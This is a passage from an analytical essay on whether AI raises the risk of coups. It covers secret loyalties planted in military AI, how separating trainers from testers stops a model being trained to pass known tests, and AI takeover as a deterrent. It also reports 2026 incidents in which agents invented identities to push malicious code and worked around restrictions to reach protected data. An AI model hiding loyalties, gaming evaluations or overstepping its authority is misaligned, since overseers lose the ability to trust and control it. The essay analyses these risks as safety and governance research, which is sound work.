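A company leader could instead try to hide loyalties in the systems his company sells to the military. Davidson takes this route seriously but gives a good reason to think it would be hard. A general-purpose model would probably help design hundreds of specialised systems rather than control the weapons directly. Those systems would control hundreds of kinds of equipment and interact in complicated ways, and the hidden loyalty would have to survive in enough of them. Contractors would have people or other AI systems review the designs. The armed forces already worry about Chinese spies inside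 AI companies, and people searching for a foreign back door might well find a domestic one.

Suppose that a loyalty has to pass separate reviews in 20 systems, with a 95% chance of escaping notice each time. It escapes all 20 only about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). This calculation overstates the defenders' chance of catching it, because reviewers who use the same methods tend to miss the same things. But it also leaves out an advantage the defenders have, which is that reviewers who found the loyalty in one system would recheck the others.

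The leader would also have to deceive at least part of his own company. Davidson expects that the staff who shape a model's character would insert the loyalty and other staff would run the tests meant to catch it. If the first group can read the tests, it can train the model to pass them without accomplices among the testers. Companies can prevent this by keeping the two groups separate. A leader who had already replaced most of his staff with obedient AI would not face these obstacles, but someone might notice the replacement.

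A company with far better AI than anyone else's could in principle do without the existing army and build its own weapons in automated factories. Davidson grants that this depends on some of the more science-fictional claims about superintelligence. It would also take land, materials and time, and a government that was paying attention could see the buildup.

### What existed in late 2026

By late 2026 parts of the state had adopted AI very quickly, while others had hardly changed.

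Office work changed fastest. In the US, the defence department launched GenAI.mil, an internal generative AI platform, 54 days after its leaders ordered it. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that within about six months it had 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of the defence workforce, who had built 100,000 AI agents. These agents handle documents and do not command troops. They could help a plotter with staff work, and a habit of relying on them might later matter a good deal.

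AI has also sped up the choice of targets. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in one 38-day campaign. It reports that the staff of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, claim to have since raised the pace of targeting to 5,000 in a single day. The magazine questions whether the Pentagon can evaluate such tools before it deploys them. Faster targeting helps a coup plotter only if someone obeys the order to fire.

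Steckler (2026) notes in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that pilots still fly most of the drones that armies call "AI-enabled". He adds that these drones use narrow AI, not the general-purpose models that worry Forethought, and that crews have to switch them on or load them onto catapults. As a company commander in the US Army, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He believes AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

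The US military has over two million troops and about 750 overseas bases, and it replaces old equipment slowly. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Steckler counts eight bottlenecks that slow the spread of military AI, using autonomous drones as his case. According to the summary published by GovAI, an AI governance research group, the low-cost drones changing the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East are semi-autonomous.

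Steckler's sceptical essay is about AI systems that seize power for themselves, but its arguments also bear on human plotters. They give strong reason to doubt that a company leader or a hacker could stage a coup, since either would have to capture equipment that is mostly offline, guarded and operated by people. The arguments are weaker for a president, who already commands those people and needs machines only to carry out orders they would refuse.

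The difference in pace also helps presidents. If office software spreads in months but weapons take decades to replace, a government could automate surveillance and administration long before it had a robot army. But until then, its president would still need human soldiers if crowds blocked the way, as they did in Seoul.

AI has advanced further in cyber operations than in military autonomy. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Claude Mythos, Anthropic's 2026 model, could carry out multi-stage attacks and find and exploit software flaws by itself. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release to the public. It gave access to its own staff, a few customers and a group of partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, which were to use it to repair their own defences.

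An early lead of this kind is a mild form of exclusive access. Access would have been much more exclusive if Anthropic had kept the model to itself. Hacking a bank or a ministry also falls far short of governing a country. Hacking could silence a broadcaster or cut an army's communications at a critical moment, which might be enough for a coup that already had soldiers to succeed. A plotter could seize weapons by hacking only if the state had already networked and automated them.

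The evidence on persuasion is harder to apply. Davidson told AXRP that he was surprised by how well AI did in recent studies. In one, University of Zurich researchers let AI argue with users of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Speaking from memory, Davidson said the AI scored near the top of the human range. Filan thought the work would probably go unpublished because it broke the forum's rules.

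A colonel who joins a coup risks his life, unlike a stranger who only changes his opinion. Singh's interviews in Ghana also suggest that an officer's opinions matter less than his guess about who will win. A persuasive AI would therefore help most by making a coup look likely to succeed, and somewhat less by making it look right. Davidson expects skill at political strategy to arrive later than skill at coding, because developers have no quick automatic way to score a political plan.

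### Rules, contracts and rival suppliers

Developers can lower a plotter's $p$ by building systems that refuse to help. Forethought recommends that they write rules against assisting coups into their contracts with governments and into their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Anthropic has a similar document, which it calls a constitution, where it tells Claude not to help anyone seize illegitimate power.

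A rule like this works only as well as the model can recognise what it is being asked to do, and a plot can consist of many requests that each look innocent. The rule's wording also matters. Forethought imagines a company whose AI engineers follow any legal instruction. If the head of the company told them to put a secret loyalty into the next model, they would comply as long as no law forbade it. It also imagines a military system that must obey both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on which comes first.

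Filan raised the opposite worry, that machines might follow the law too closely. The United States exists because colonists broke British law, and someone would have to decide in advance how an automated army should respond to a future crisis of that kind. Davidson suggested that a system could follow the ruling it predicts the Supreme Court would make if the judges were acting in good faith. The good-faith condition is meant to prevent a court that had joined the plot from ordering the machines to help, but it also leaves the machines to decide whether the judges have joined.

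Contracts are a second barrier, and in 2026 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought Anthropic over them. The company allowed national security work but prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the court's opinion, reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February, a day before his deadline. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days.

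The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked a wider set of measures against Anthropic. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier but not to punish the company for its refusal and its public criticism, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion. It read the law behind that exclusion as not requiring bad intent.

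That second ruling matters for coups because the judges accepted that an AI model's refusal to cooperate could be a risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of the government's evidence. When researchers at one agency put questions to Claude, the model would not answer them, and Anthropic had complained that an operation under consideration would breach its terms of use. The department feared that a model might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation and cause deaths, and the court found that fear reasonable. A supplier can now lose a contract for building a machine that refuses orders, even though soldiers' refusal is one of the main protections against illegal orders.

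The department's position has some merit, because a defence system that misreads the situation could stop working in a real war. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also relied on Anthropic's influence over the model through training and, in theory, through updates. That reasoning is close to the worry about secret loyalties. If a state could never exclude a supplier on such grounds, a company leader could capture the state more easily.

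The disputed terms did not mention coups, but they concerned autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, two of the tools a self-coup would need most. An "any lawful use" clause does not permit an obviously illegal coup, but it leaves the customer to judge what is lawful, at least until a court intervenes, which took four months in South Korea.

The case was still open in November. Seventeen former national security officials had asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, arguing in a brief that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to exclusion (quoted in MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The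 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Using several suppliers is a third barrier. Davidson thinks that two companies would provide much of the benefit. Each could test the other's models for hidden loyalties. A robot could also run on one company's system while the other company's system could switch it off, so a plotter would need to corrupt both.

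Buying AI from several suppliers protects much better against a company leader than against a president. If the government can require every supplier to build systems that put the president's orders first, adding a second supplier does not constrain him. The Anthropic case is a small example of this problem. When Anthropic would not accept the department's terms, Judge Lin's ruling and the appeals court's both left the department free to buy from another company. Forethought therefore also recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, however many companies supply it.

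### Whether a plotter can trust his own machines

A plotter who replaces soldiers with AI no longer has to worry about their scruples, but the AI might have aims of its own. Filan suggested to Davidson that this is a reason for hope. A company leader who manages to build a model with a secret loyalty has learned that a model can hide its loyalties, so he should wonder whether this one is hiding something from him. Even if he is 95% sure it isn't, he would be accepting a 5% chance of handing the world to a hostile AI. That is a large risk to take for more power, since the heads of AI companies already have comfortable lives.

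Davidson replied that a model able to deceive may not be inclined to, and that the company may have good evidence about its model's aims. The company also taught the model to pass particular tests, which is much easier than getting it to pass strict tests it has never seen. He argued that if the company was willing to release the model anyway, it had already accepted the risk that the model's real aims differ from the intended ones. He did not see why training the model to be loyal to one man would make that risk much larger.

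The attempt threshold makes the disagreement clearer. Take the base-case payoffs, with 10 for winning, −30 for failing and 0 for staying put, and suppose the plotter values an AI takeover at −190, a little over six times as bad as a failed coup. If a successful coup carries a 5% chance of takeover and staying put carries none, winning is worth

$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-190) = 0$$

which is no better than doing nothing. His threshold rises from 0.75 to 1, and he never tries. If he thinks that the same 5% risk hangs over him whatever he does, it lowers all three payoffs in the same proportion and the threshold stays at 0.75. So Filan's argument depends on the extra risk that the coup adds, and a plotter who is already gambling with the world has little reason to be deterred by it.

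Filan answered that a coup would probably add some risk, because the plotter would have to push his AI systems into the army faster and more widely than he otherwise would, to get them there before anyone else's. Davidson had not thought of this and agreed it was a good point, though he expects companies to deploy their models widely anyway. If the push raised the risk from 5% to 6%, whether or not the coup succeeded, the threshold for attempting one would be about an 80% chance of success. That would stop some plotters, but not one who expected a 90% chance.

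Misalignment deters a plotter only if he suspects it. Forethought points out that a coup with systems nobody suspected of being misaligned could succeed for a while, until the machines took power from the man who had used them. Obvious misalignment is a better deterrent, because a president who knew that his robot soldiers were unreliable would be foolish to depend on them.

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes two reports from 2026 of AI agents that clearly exceeded their authority. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. One tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval, but a human maintainer rejected it. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had, among other things, submitted a sensitive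 form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach protected data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

An agent that goes too far in pursuing its assigned task has a different fault from one that is waiting to seize power, and these reports do not measure how often a model secretly has a different goal. The institute had also deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were switched off.

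An agent that oversteps its instructions would still worry a conspirator, because he depends on secrecy. The institute noticed unusual data transfers and isolated the machines within an hour. If a plot involved ten separate jobs and an agent had an 8% chance of overstepping in each, roughly the rate in that test, there would be a 57% chance of at least one incident, though some would go unnoticed. A careful plotter might decide that relying on a few trusted colonels was less risky. That could change once developers had trained agents to stay within their instructions, unless they had also trained them to refuse to help with a coup.

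## Whether AI changes what there is to win and lose

AI could make a coup more tempting without making it easier. A plotter's attempt threshold, $(S-F)/(W-F)$, depends on how much he values winning ($W$), staying put ($S$) and failing ($F$). In the base case, $W = 10$, $S = 0$ and $F = -30$, so the threshold is 0.75. For now, we assume that the plotter has no rival who might seize power first, since such a rival would also change the payoffs.

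### A bigger prize

A ruler who takes power with human help has to reward his backers. Generals want ministries, soldiers want higher wages, and backers who feel cheated may stage the next coup. If loyal AI replaced them, as Forethought envisages, he could stop rewarding them. If he had expected to give up half the value of office to keep his backers happy, he could now keep all of it, so $W$ would double to 20 and the threshold would fall to 0.6.

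His allies might expect this. A colonel who thinks a machine will replace him a year after the coup has less reason to join it, so the same prospect that benefits the leader makes it harder for him to recruit any people he still needs.

Control of the state could also become more valuable. In *Extreme power concentration*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours expects automation to move income from workers to the owners of capital. In its invented scenario, AI companies provide most of the US government's tax revenue by 2032. Whoever controlled such a government could fund it largely by taxing a handful of companies and would depend much less on millions of taxpayers.

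AI might also make power last longer. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could preserve a ruler's aims almost indefinitely. Dictatorships often change course when the dictator dies or his heirs want something else. Software can be copied exactly and stored in many places, so AI systems could keep checking their conduct against an unchanged record of what the founder wanted. The paper argues that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and protect it, but a junta in one country would not have that protection.

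The value of a longer reign depends on how patient the plotter is. Suppose each year in power is worth $b$ to him, he has a chance $h$ of losing power in any year, and he values each year a fraction $r$ less than the year before. His reign is then worth roughly

$$\frac{b}{r+h}$$

With a 10% yearly chance of losing power and a 2% discount rate, the reign is worth about $8.3b$. If AI reduced the chance of losing power to zero, the reign would be worth $50b$, six times as much. That would raise $W$ from 10 to 60 and lower the threshold, the chance of success above which a plotter would try, from 0.75 to 30/90, or about 0.33.

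A less patient plotter gains much less from permanent rule. With a discount of 5%, it is worth only three times as much as ordinary rule, so $W$ rises to 30 and the threshold falls to 0.5. Setting $h$ to zero also assumes either that the ruler never dies or that he cares as much about machines pursuing his aims after his death as about ruling in person. Some founders of states and religions may have cared that much about their followers continuing their work, but many ambitious people want to enjoy power while they are alive.

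A coup might also bring power abroad. Forethought suggests that very rapid AI progress could let one country dominate all the others, so whoever seized that country might control the rest of the world. It names the United States as the current leader and China as a possible later one. This would raise $W$ enormously for a plotter in either country but hardly at all for one in Mali, whose presidency might even be worth less in a world that another country dominated. Even in a leading country, seizing the government would fall far short of ruling the world. 80,000 Hours points out that no country today earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and that even the most powerful government does not make all the important decisions.

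A plotter who relies on AI to seize power also risks the AI keeping that power for itself. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to Forethought's report, adds that such a plotter can't easily use people to control the AI at the same time.

That risk deters a plotter less when the prize is larger. A 5% chance of an AI takeover, again valued at −190, was enough to stop a plotter with the base-case payoffs. But it lowers a prize of 60 only to 47.5, and the threshold is still only 0.39.

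### The value of staying put

An officer in a country that AI has made rich might live comfortably without risking prison. If $W$ is 60 and $S$, the value of staying put, rises from 0 to 10, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.44, which is far too little to cancel the effect of the larger prize. To bring the threshold back to 0.75, $S$ would have to be 37.5, well over half the value of ruling.

If AI enriches everyone but does little for rulers in particular, with $W$ at 20 and $S$ at 10, the threshold is 0.8, which is higher than in the base case. So general prosperity should discourage coups only if it does not make power much more valuable.

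A government can also raise $S$ deliberately. *Buying Peace?*, a study of civil war between 1985 and 1999, argues that oil-rich states can use corruption to keep the peace, because they have the money to give restless groups private privileges in exchange for loyalty. A government with large revenues from AI could buy its generals' loyalty in the same way.

A ruler whose machines could do his officers' work would have little reason to keep paying for their loyalty. 80,000 Hours makes the same argument about citizens in general. Governments currently gain from having healthy and contented people, who work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel, but a government that got its revenue from AI companies would lose much of its incentive to keep people that way. The officers' $S$ might therefore rise while AI was making the state rich and then fall when automation reached the army.

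Mass unemployment could lower $S$ for other people too. Politicians might lose their voters and their careers, and officers might be angry on behalf of the class or region they came from, which Finer counted among the motives for military intervention. If $S$ fell to −10 and nothing else changed from the base case, the threshold would fall to 0.5. But a plotter who took power would also have to deal with the crisis, which could lower $W$. If $W$ fell by 10 as well, the threshold would fall only to 0.67.

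Coup research, including Belkin and Schofer's account and Powell's results, gives economic hardship a secondary role. The LSE students list economic conditions among several overlapping causes and think researchers can flag a raised risk but not predict when a coup will happen. The form of unrest also seems to matter. In countries fighting insurgencies between 1950 and 2005, strikes raised the risk of a coup, but demonstrations and riots did not. People who have lost their jobs to AI can demonstrate but can't strike, so job losses might produce less of the kind of unrest that raised the risk of coups. This is a guess from wartime data, and no country has yet been through unemployment of this kind.

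### The cost of failing

The base-case value of −30 for failure is an average over what might happen to the plotter afterwards. Suppose punishment is worth −40 to him, escaping it is worth 0, and three failed plotters in four are punished. If AI surveillance made punishment certain, $F$ would fall to −40 and the threshold would rise to 0.8. The change is small because a failed coup is already very dangerous.

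A government that depended less on its officers might also punish them more harshly. A ruler may hesitate to imprison half his commanders after a failed coup because he needs them to lead the troops. If machines could replace them, he could purge far more people, including those who merely stood aside. Fear of such a purge might deter some officers from joining a coup, but it might also make those already involved fight on when they would once have surrendered.

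For a president, however, AI could make failure less dangerous by making the preparations look lawful. He can ask openly for loyal AI systems, which Forethought notes would serve his interests even if he had no plan to seize power. If he later judges his chances too low, he can stop, and a prosecutor would have trouble proving that he had planned a coup. If this halved the share of failures that end in punishment, from 75% to 37.5%, $F$ would rise to −15 and the threshold would fall to 0.6.

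Preparing with software instead of friendly generals protects a president only until he gives a plainly illegal order. South Korea's Yoon Suk Yeol, who sent troops to the National Assembly and received a life sentence, would have gained little from it. A president who moved in small steps and never sent in troops would gain much more.

The head of an AI company who plants a secret loyalty in an AI system is in a worse position than someone who already holds office, because the preparation is incriminating and could expose him even if he abandons the plan. Less severe consequences for failure are therefore mainly a reason to expect more attempts by officeholders.

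### Oil as a test

These calculations assume that people try harder to seize power when it is worth more. Nobody can test this on AI yet. The closest evidence comes from oil, which gives whoever controls the state large revenues to spend. If oil raised $W$ and changed nothing else, there should be more coup attempts, and a smaller share should succeed because plotters would accept worse odds.

The effect of oil is hard to measure because politics influences where companies look for it. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* (Cassidy 2019) cites research on places where oil might lie across a national border, which found 95% more exploratory drilling on the side with better institutions. A simple comparison of countries could therefore make it look as if oil increases stability when stable countries had only attracted more drilling.

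Cassidy uses geology to deal with this. Oil forms in sedimentary basins, low areas of the Earth's crust where material has collected over millions of years, and governments can't influence where these lie. He used one type of basin to predict how much oil each country produced between 1966 and 2008, then compared political outcomes using only the predicted amounts. He found no statistically significant effect on coup attempts. A simple comparison without the geology gave the same result, and using other types of basin hardly changed it. This is evidence against a large effect, though a modest one is still possible.

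Cotet and Tsui reached a similar result in *Oil and Conflict* with historical data on oil discoveries. They found that coup attempts were uncorrelated with oil wealth, and that the link between oil reserves and the outbreak of civil war disappeared once they allowed for lasting differences between countries. As a further check, they used the luck in exploration, since two countries may drill equally hard and only one find oil.

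Not all the research agrees. At least one global analysis finds more coup attempts in oil-rich states but not more successful coups. The rule predicts roughly this pattern if a larger prize makes plotters accept worse odds.

The location of the oil may explain some of the disagreement. *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?* (Nordvik, 2019) found that when oil prices jumped, coups became more likely in countries with mostly onshore oil and less likely in those with mostly offshore oil. A working-paper version (Nordvik, 2014) found the same contrast across 172 countries from 1900 to 2012. Nordvik thinks the likely reason is that onshore oil leads governments to build up their armies, which can then turn on them, while offshore oil does not.

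This counts against the idea that the prize drives coups. A barrel of offshore oil is worth as much to a new ruler as a barrel of onshore oil, so a larger $W$ should have encouraged coups in both groups of countries. If Nordvik is right, onshore oil encourages coups mainly by giving officers more force, which raises $p$.

Langø, Bell and Wolford (2022), in *Oil discovery, oil production, and coups d’état*, suggest why oil may tempt plotters even though its overall link to coups is weak. In their model, oil makes the state more valuable to capture but also gives the ruler money to protect himself and buy off potential plotters. Once the money is flowing, these effects cancel out. Just after a discovery, however, everyone knows that the state will soon be worth more, but the ruler has not yet been paid. In their data for 1980 to 2010, coup attempts were especially likely during this gap between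 discovery and revenue, and also likely to fail, which fits the model. The timing suggests that plotters respond to a prize, but it can't separate the effect of the prize from the effect of knowing that the opportunity would soon close.

Studies of armed conflict are also mixed. Lei and Michaels (2011), in *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?*, found that giant discoveries since 1946 raised the incidence of internal conflict by about five to eight percentage points. The increase was especially large in countries that had had a conflict or a coup in the previous decade. But Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei (2022), in *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation*, studied 132 countries and found that, as in the coup data, oil windfalls made conflict worse where the oil was on land and eased it where the oil was at sea. They attribute this difference to oil's effect on the capacity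 to fight. Rebels also differ from coup plotters because they can sometimes profit from an oilfield without capturing the capital.

Together, the oil studies suggest that a larger prize alone has at most a modest effect on coup attempts by officers, because the same wealth usually strengthens the ruler. AI would probably work similarly, since it offers rulers both money and better tools for watching their armies.

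The studies offer much less evidence on self-coups, which standard coup data leave out. The offsetting effect that Langø and colleagues describe would not restrain a president who stages one, because he doesn't need protection from himself. Cassidy found that oil made countries less democratic. Raising a country's oil production by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much countries differ, lowered its democracy score in 2008 by about as much as the gap between the United States and Kenya. The estimate shrank and lost its statistical significance when he accounted for the share of Muslims in the population in 1950. Even if the estimate is right, oil may not have made leaders want power more. Cassidy thinks his results on taxation fit a theory in which autocrats use oil money to keep the public quiet, which would make it easier for them to hold on to power.

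Oil is also a small prize compared with the one in the lock-in argument. An oil-rich dictator still grows old, has to pay his generals and rarely dominates his neighbours. The studies may be a fair guide to what happens if AI raises $W$ from 10 to 15, but we can't use them to settle what would happen if $W$ rose to 60.

### Who wants that much power

A sceptic could accept that AI greatly increases what a coup could win and still doubt that many people would want the larger prize. On AXRP, Filan pointed out that the heads of AI companies already live comfortably. Someone who has a private jet gains little from owning a thousand, and ruling eight billion people may not feel much better than ruling fifty million.

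The chance of success a plotter needs before he attempts a coup depends heavily on how much he values ruling more people. The world has about 160 times as many people as a country of 50 million. If he valued power in proportion to the number of people he ruled, and the country alone was worth 10 to him, the world would be worth 1,600, and he would attempt a coup even if his chance of success were only 2%. If each tenfold increase in the number of subjects added only 2 to the value, the world would be worth about 14.4, and he would need a 68% chance, not far below the base case.

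Most people's desires are probably closer to the second kind, at least for money and comfort. But power can also serve aims with no obvious limit, such as spreading a religion or remaking society. A ruler who wants the whole world to follow his beliefs may value the last billion people as much as the first, and so may someone who sincerely thinks he would govern better than anyone else.

It would take only a few such people. Suppose 100 people could realistically stage a coup, and each had a one in 50 chance of valuing power in proportion to its size. The chance that at least one of them did would be about 87% ($1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$). The real proportion is unknown. It may be higher among people at the top of armies, governments and companies than in the general population, because people who reach the top have usually wanted to for years.

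This reply is reasonable, but the oil evidence limits it. Oil states have ambitious officers too. If a few unusual people were enough for a larger prize to lead to many more coup attempts, the increase should be easier to see. There may be no such clear increase because an ambitious officer has had to recruit colleagues with more ordinary desires, who want good odds before they risk their lives. A president or company head whose machines did most of the work of a coup would need to persuade far fewer people.

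## Fear of rivals and the temptation to move first

In 1971 Idi Amin, the head of Uganda's army, overthrew President Milton Obote, whose protégé he had been. Obote had survived two assassination attempts and had noticed Amin recruiting soldiers from his own ethnic group. According to Harkness's *When Soldiers Rebel*, Obote decided to limit the officer corps to his own Langi group and the allied Acholi, and Amin struck first because he expected to lose his place. Amin claimed that Obote and senior officers had just met in secret to plan how Langi and Acholi troops, already about three-quarters of the army, would disarm everyone else. Amin had an obvious reason to claim this after taking power, but his fear was reasonable even if the meeting never happened, because Obote had purged the army's Baganda soldiers a few years earlier.

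A pre-emptive coup is a seizure of power made mainly to stop a rival from seizing it first. Amin's rival already held the presidency, but the reasoning is much the same. A plotter who fears a rival need not want power any more than he did before. His fear lowers $S$, the value of staying put, so he will accept a lower chance of success.

Obote and Amin might both have preferred a deal in which Amin kept his command and Obote kept his office. But once Obote had his own men in place, nothing would have held him to a promise not to purge Amin, and Amin would still have had the troops to break a promise of loyalty. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which rivals would both gain from restraint but neither can credibly promise it.

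### Purges and the coups they provoke

*The Enemy Within* (Roessler 2011) argues that this problem is common in sub-Saharan Africa among rulers who share control of the armed forces. No faction can be sure that the others won't use their soldiers to take all the power. A review by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, explains that members of such a coalition therefore build personal networks in the security services to protect themselves. These networks look a lot like preparation for a coup, as Amin's recruiting did to Obote, so each side's precautions give the other more to fear.

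Roessler combined data on which ethnic groups held power with his own records of the ethnicity of plotters and rebels. Rulers were more likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power than to exclude other groups in the government. In the first three years after losing their place in the government, these former allies and their ethnic groups were 16 times more likely to rebel than when they had shared power. Roessler concludes that rulers exchange the risk of a coup for the risk of a civil war.

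Harkness thinks exclusion can raise both risks at once, so it may not simply exchange one for the other. Soldiers who expect to be pushed out have the strongest motive to act, and they still have their weapons. In *The Ethnic Army and the State* (2016), she found that African leaders provoked coup attempts when they tried to build ethnic armies or to dismantle those their predecessors had built. According to the Africa Center's summary of this work, coup attempts were four times as likely where early leaders had based their armies on ethnicity.

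Rulers carry out purges openly even though purges may provoke coups. As an explanation, Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, proposed that rulers wait to purge officers until the officers are temporarily weak. She developed the argument, under the name Sudduth, in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2016).

In her model, a ruler first decides how severely to purge his officers. The purge takes time to work, because dismissed officers still have friends in the barracks. The officers can see it coming, and they choose between staging a coup now and waiting. A coup now succeeds with probability $p_1$. Their chance later would be $p_2$ without a purge, and a purge of severity $c$ reduces it to $p_2/(1+c)$. They strike now if

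$$p_1 > \frac{p_2}{1+c}$$

Officers have something to gain by waiting because the ruler has to offer them at least as much as they could expect from a coup. If their chance of a successful coup is 0.4 now and would recover to 0.6, he can safely purge up to a severity of 0.5, since 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. If their chance is 0.6 now and will fall to 0.4, they strike even if he purges nobody, because they know he will treat them worse once they are weaker and he can't credibly promise otherwise.

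Sudduth tested this with news reports of military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. She reasoned that officers are least able to oust a ruler just after a successful coup, because the coup has shown that enough of them support the new ruler. Dictators who had taken power in a coup did face an unusually low risk of being overthrown in another during their first years. They also purged more than other dictators in those years, often purging the people who had put them in power. More generally, purges were more likely when a country's estimated risk of a successful coup was below its usual level.

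These results are indirect evidence of pre-emption, because rulers behave as if they expect strong officers to retaliate. If rulers mostly purge when their officers can't retaliate, the purges that happen are the ones least likely to cause a coup, so simply comparing countries with and without purges would understate the danger of purging.

Rulers sometimes misjudge this. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. The army refused to obey the replacement and took over within 17 hours. But most purges do not provoke a coup attempt. *Purging Militaries* counts 1,007 purges in 116 authoritarian countries between 1965 and 2005, or about 25 a year. Powell and Thyne count about seven and a half coup attempts a year worldwide, so most purges could not have led to one even if purges had caused every attempt.

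Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, studied 114 autocracies between 1950 and 2004 and found that successful coups were more likely where there were more purges. They suggest that members of the ruling group who see colleagues jailed or killed fear for themselves and act before the same happens to them.

The data fit that explanation only loosely. The purge count comes from newspaper reports and includes the jailing of opponents outside the regime, who had no troops. Purges predicted coups two or three years later, but their effect after one year fell just short of statistical significance, and an officer who fears arrest is unlikely to wait two years. Bove and Rivera found no sign that coups lead to purges, whereas Sudduth found that they do, so their measures of purges probably capture different events.

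The cases leave little doubt that fear of removal can prompt a coup. How often it does is much less certain, partly because rulers who expect such a coup avoid provoking it.

### Two rivals who would both rather wait

The base-case plotter values winning at 10, failing at −30 and staying put at 0. He needs a 75% chance of success. Suppose now that a rival might seize power while he waits, and that living under the rival would be worth −20 to him. If the chance of this is $q$, staying put is worth $-20q$, and his attempt threshold becomes

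$$\frac{30-20q}{40}$$

With a 60% chance of success, the plotter would not try if he had no rival, but trying becomes rational once $q$ exceeds 0.3. If the rival would also have a 60% chance, $q$ is 0.6 times the probability that the rival tries, so the plotter acts once he thinks the rival is more likely than not to try.

| Belief that the rival will try | Chance that the rival takes power ($q$) | Attempt threshold | Choice with a 60% chance of success |
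|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.75 | Wait |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.675 | Wait |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 | Indifferent |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.525 | Try |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.45 | Try |

The rival can reason in the same way. If each expects the other to hold back, both thresholds are 0.75 and both hold back. If each is sure that the other will try, both thresholds are 0.45 and both try. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, even though the two people have the same ambitions and means in both cases. A rumour could change whether they try by changing what they expect of each other.

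Both rivals would be better off with restraint, which gives each of them 0. If both attempt a coup and exactly one wins, each has an even chance of 10 or −30, which averages −10.

Some of the example's deliberate simplifications matter. Two rivals who act at the same time can't both have a 60% chance of winning. If they are equal, each has at most a 50% chance, which still exceeds 0.45, so both would try. But if they interfered with each other enough to reduce each one's chance to 40%, waiting would be better even for someone certain that the other would move.

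The result also depends heavily on the loss of 20. If the plotter stood to lose 10 or less by living under the rival, no belief about the rival's plans would make him act at a 60% chance of success. Most politicians in a working democracy expect to survive their opponents' victories comfortably, and that protects the system whatever they think of those opponents.

The example also leaves out a frightened person's alternatives to a coup, such as warning the president, telling a newspaper, going to court or leaving the country. The data from Sudduth and from Bove and Rivera cover only authoritarian regimes, where the first three may be useless or dangerous. An American general who suspected a colleague of plotting would have much better options than staging a coup himself.

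### How AI could sharpen the fear

AI could make losing to a rival much worse. If it let a ruler keep power indefinitely, winning would be worth more, but defeat would be permanent. Even someone with no interest in ruling forever could be terrified of a rival doing so. If living under the rival were worth −60 instead of −20, the plotter in the example would act once $q$ exceeded 0.1, which requires only a one-in-six belief that the rival will try.

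Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified in court that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have a very big advantage and a growing lead over everyone else, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Russell was a paid expert for one side, and nobody knows whether the lead would last. But the belief could be dangerous even if it is wrong, because someone who expects a rival to gain a lasting lead may try to seize power first.

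The speed of AI progress limits what rivals can offer each other. Sudduth cites earlier theory showing that a ruler can't buy off a group that is about to lose a lot of power quickly. Suppose that ruling is worth 100, that 20 of this comes from the current year's revenue, and that officers have a 60% chance of taking power today. Ignoring the penalty for failure, a coup is worth 60 to them.

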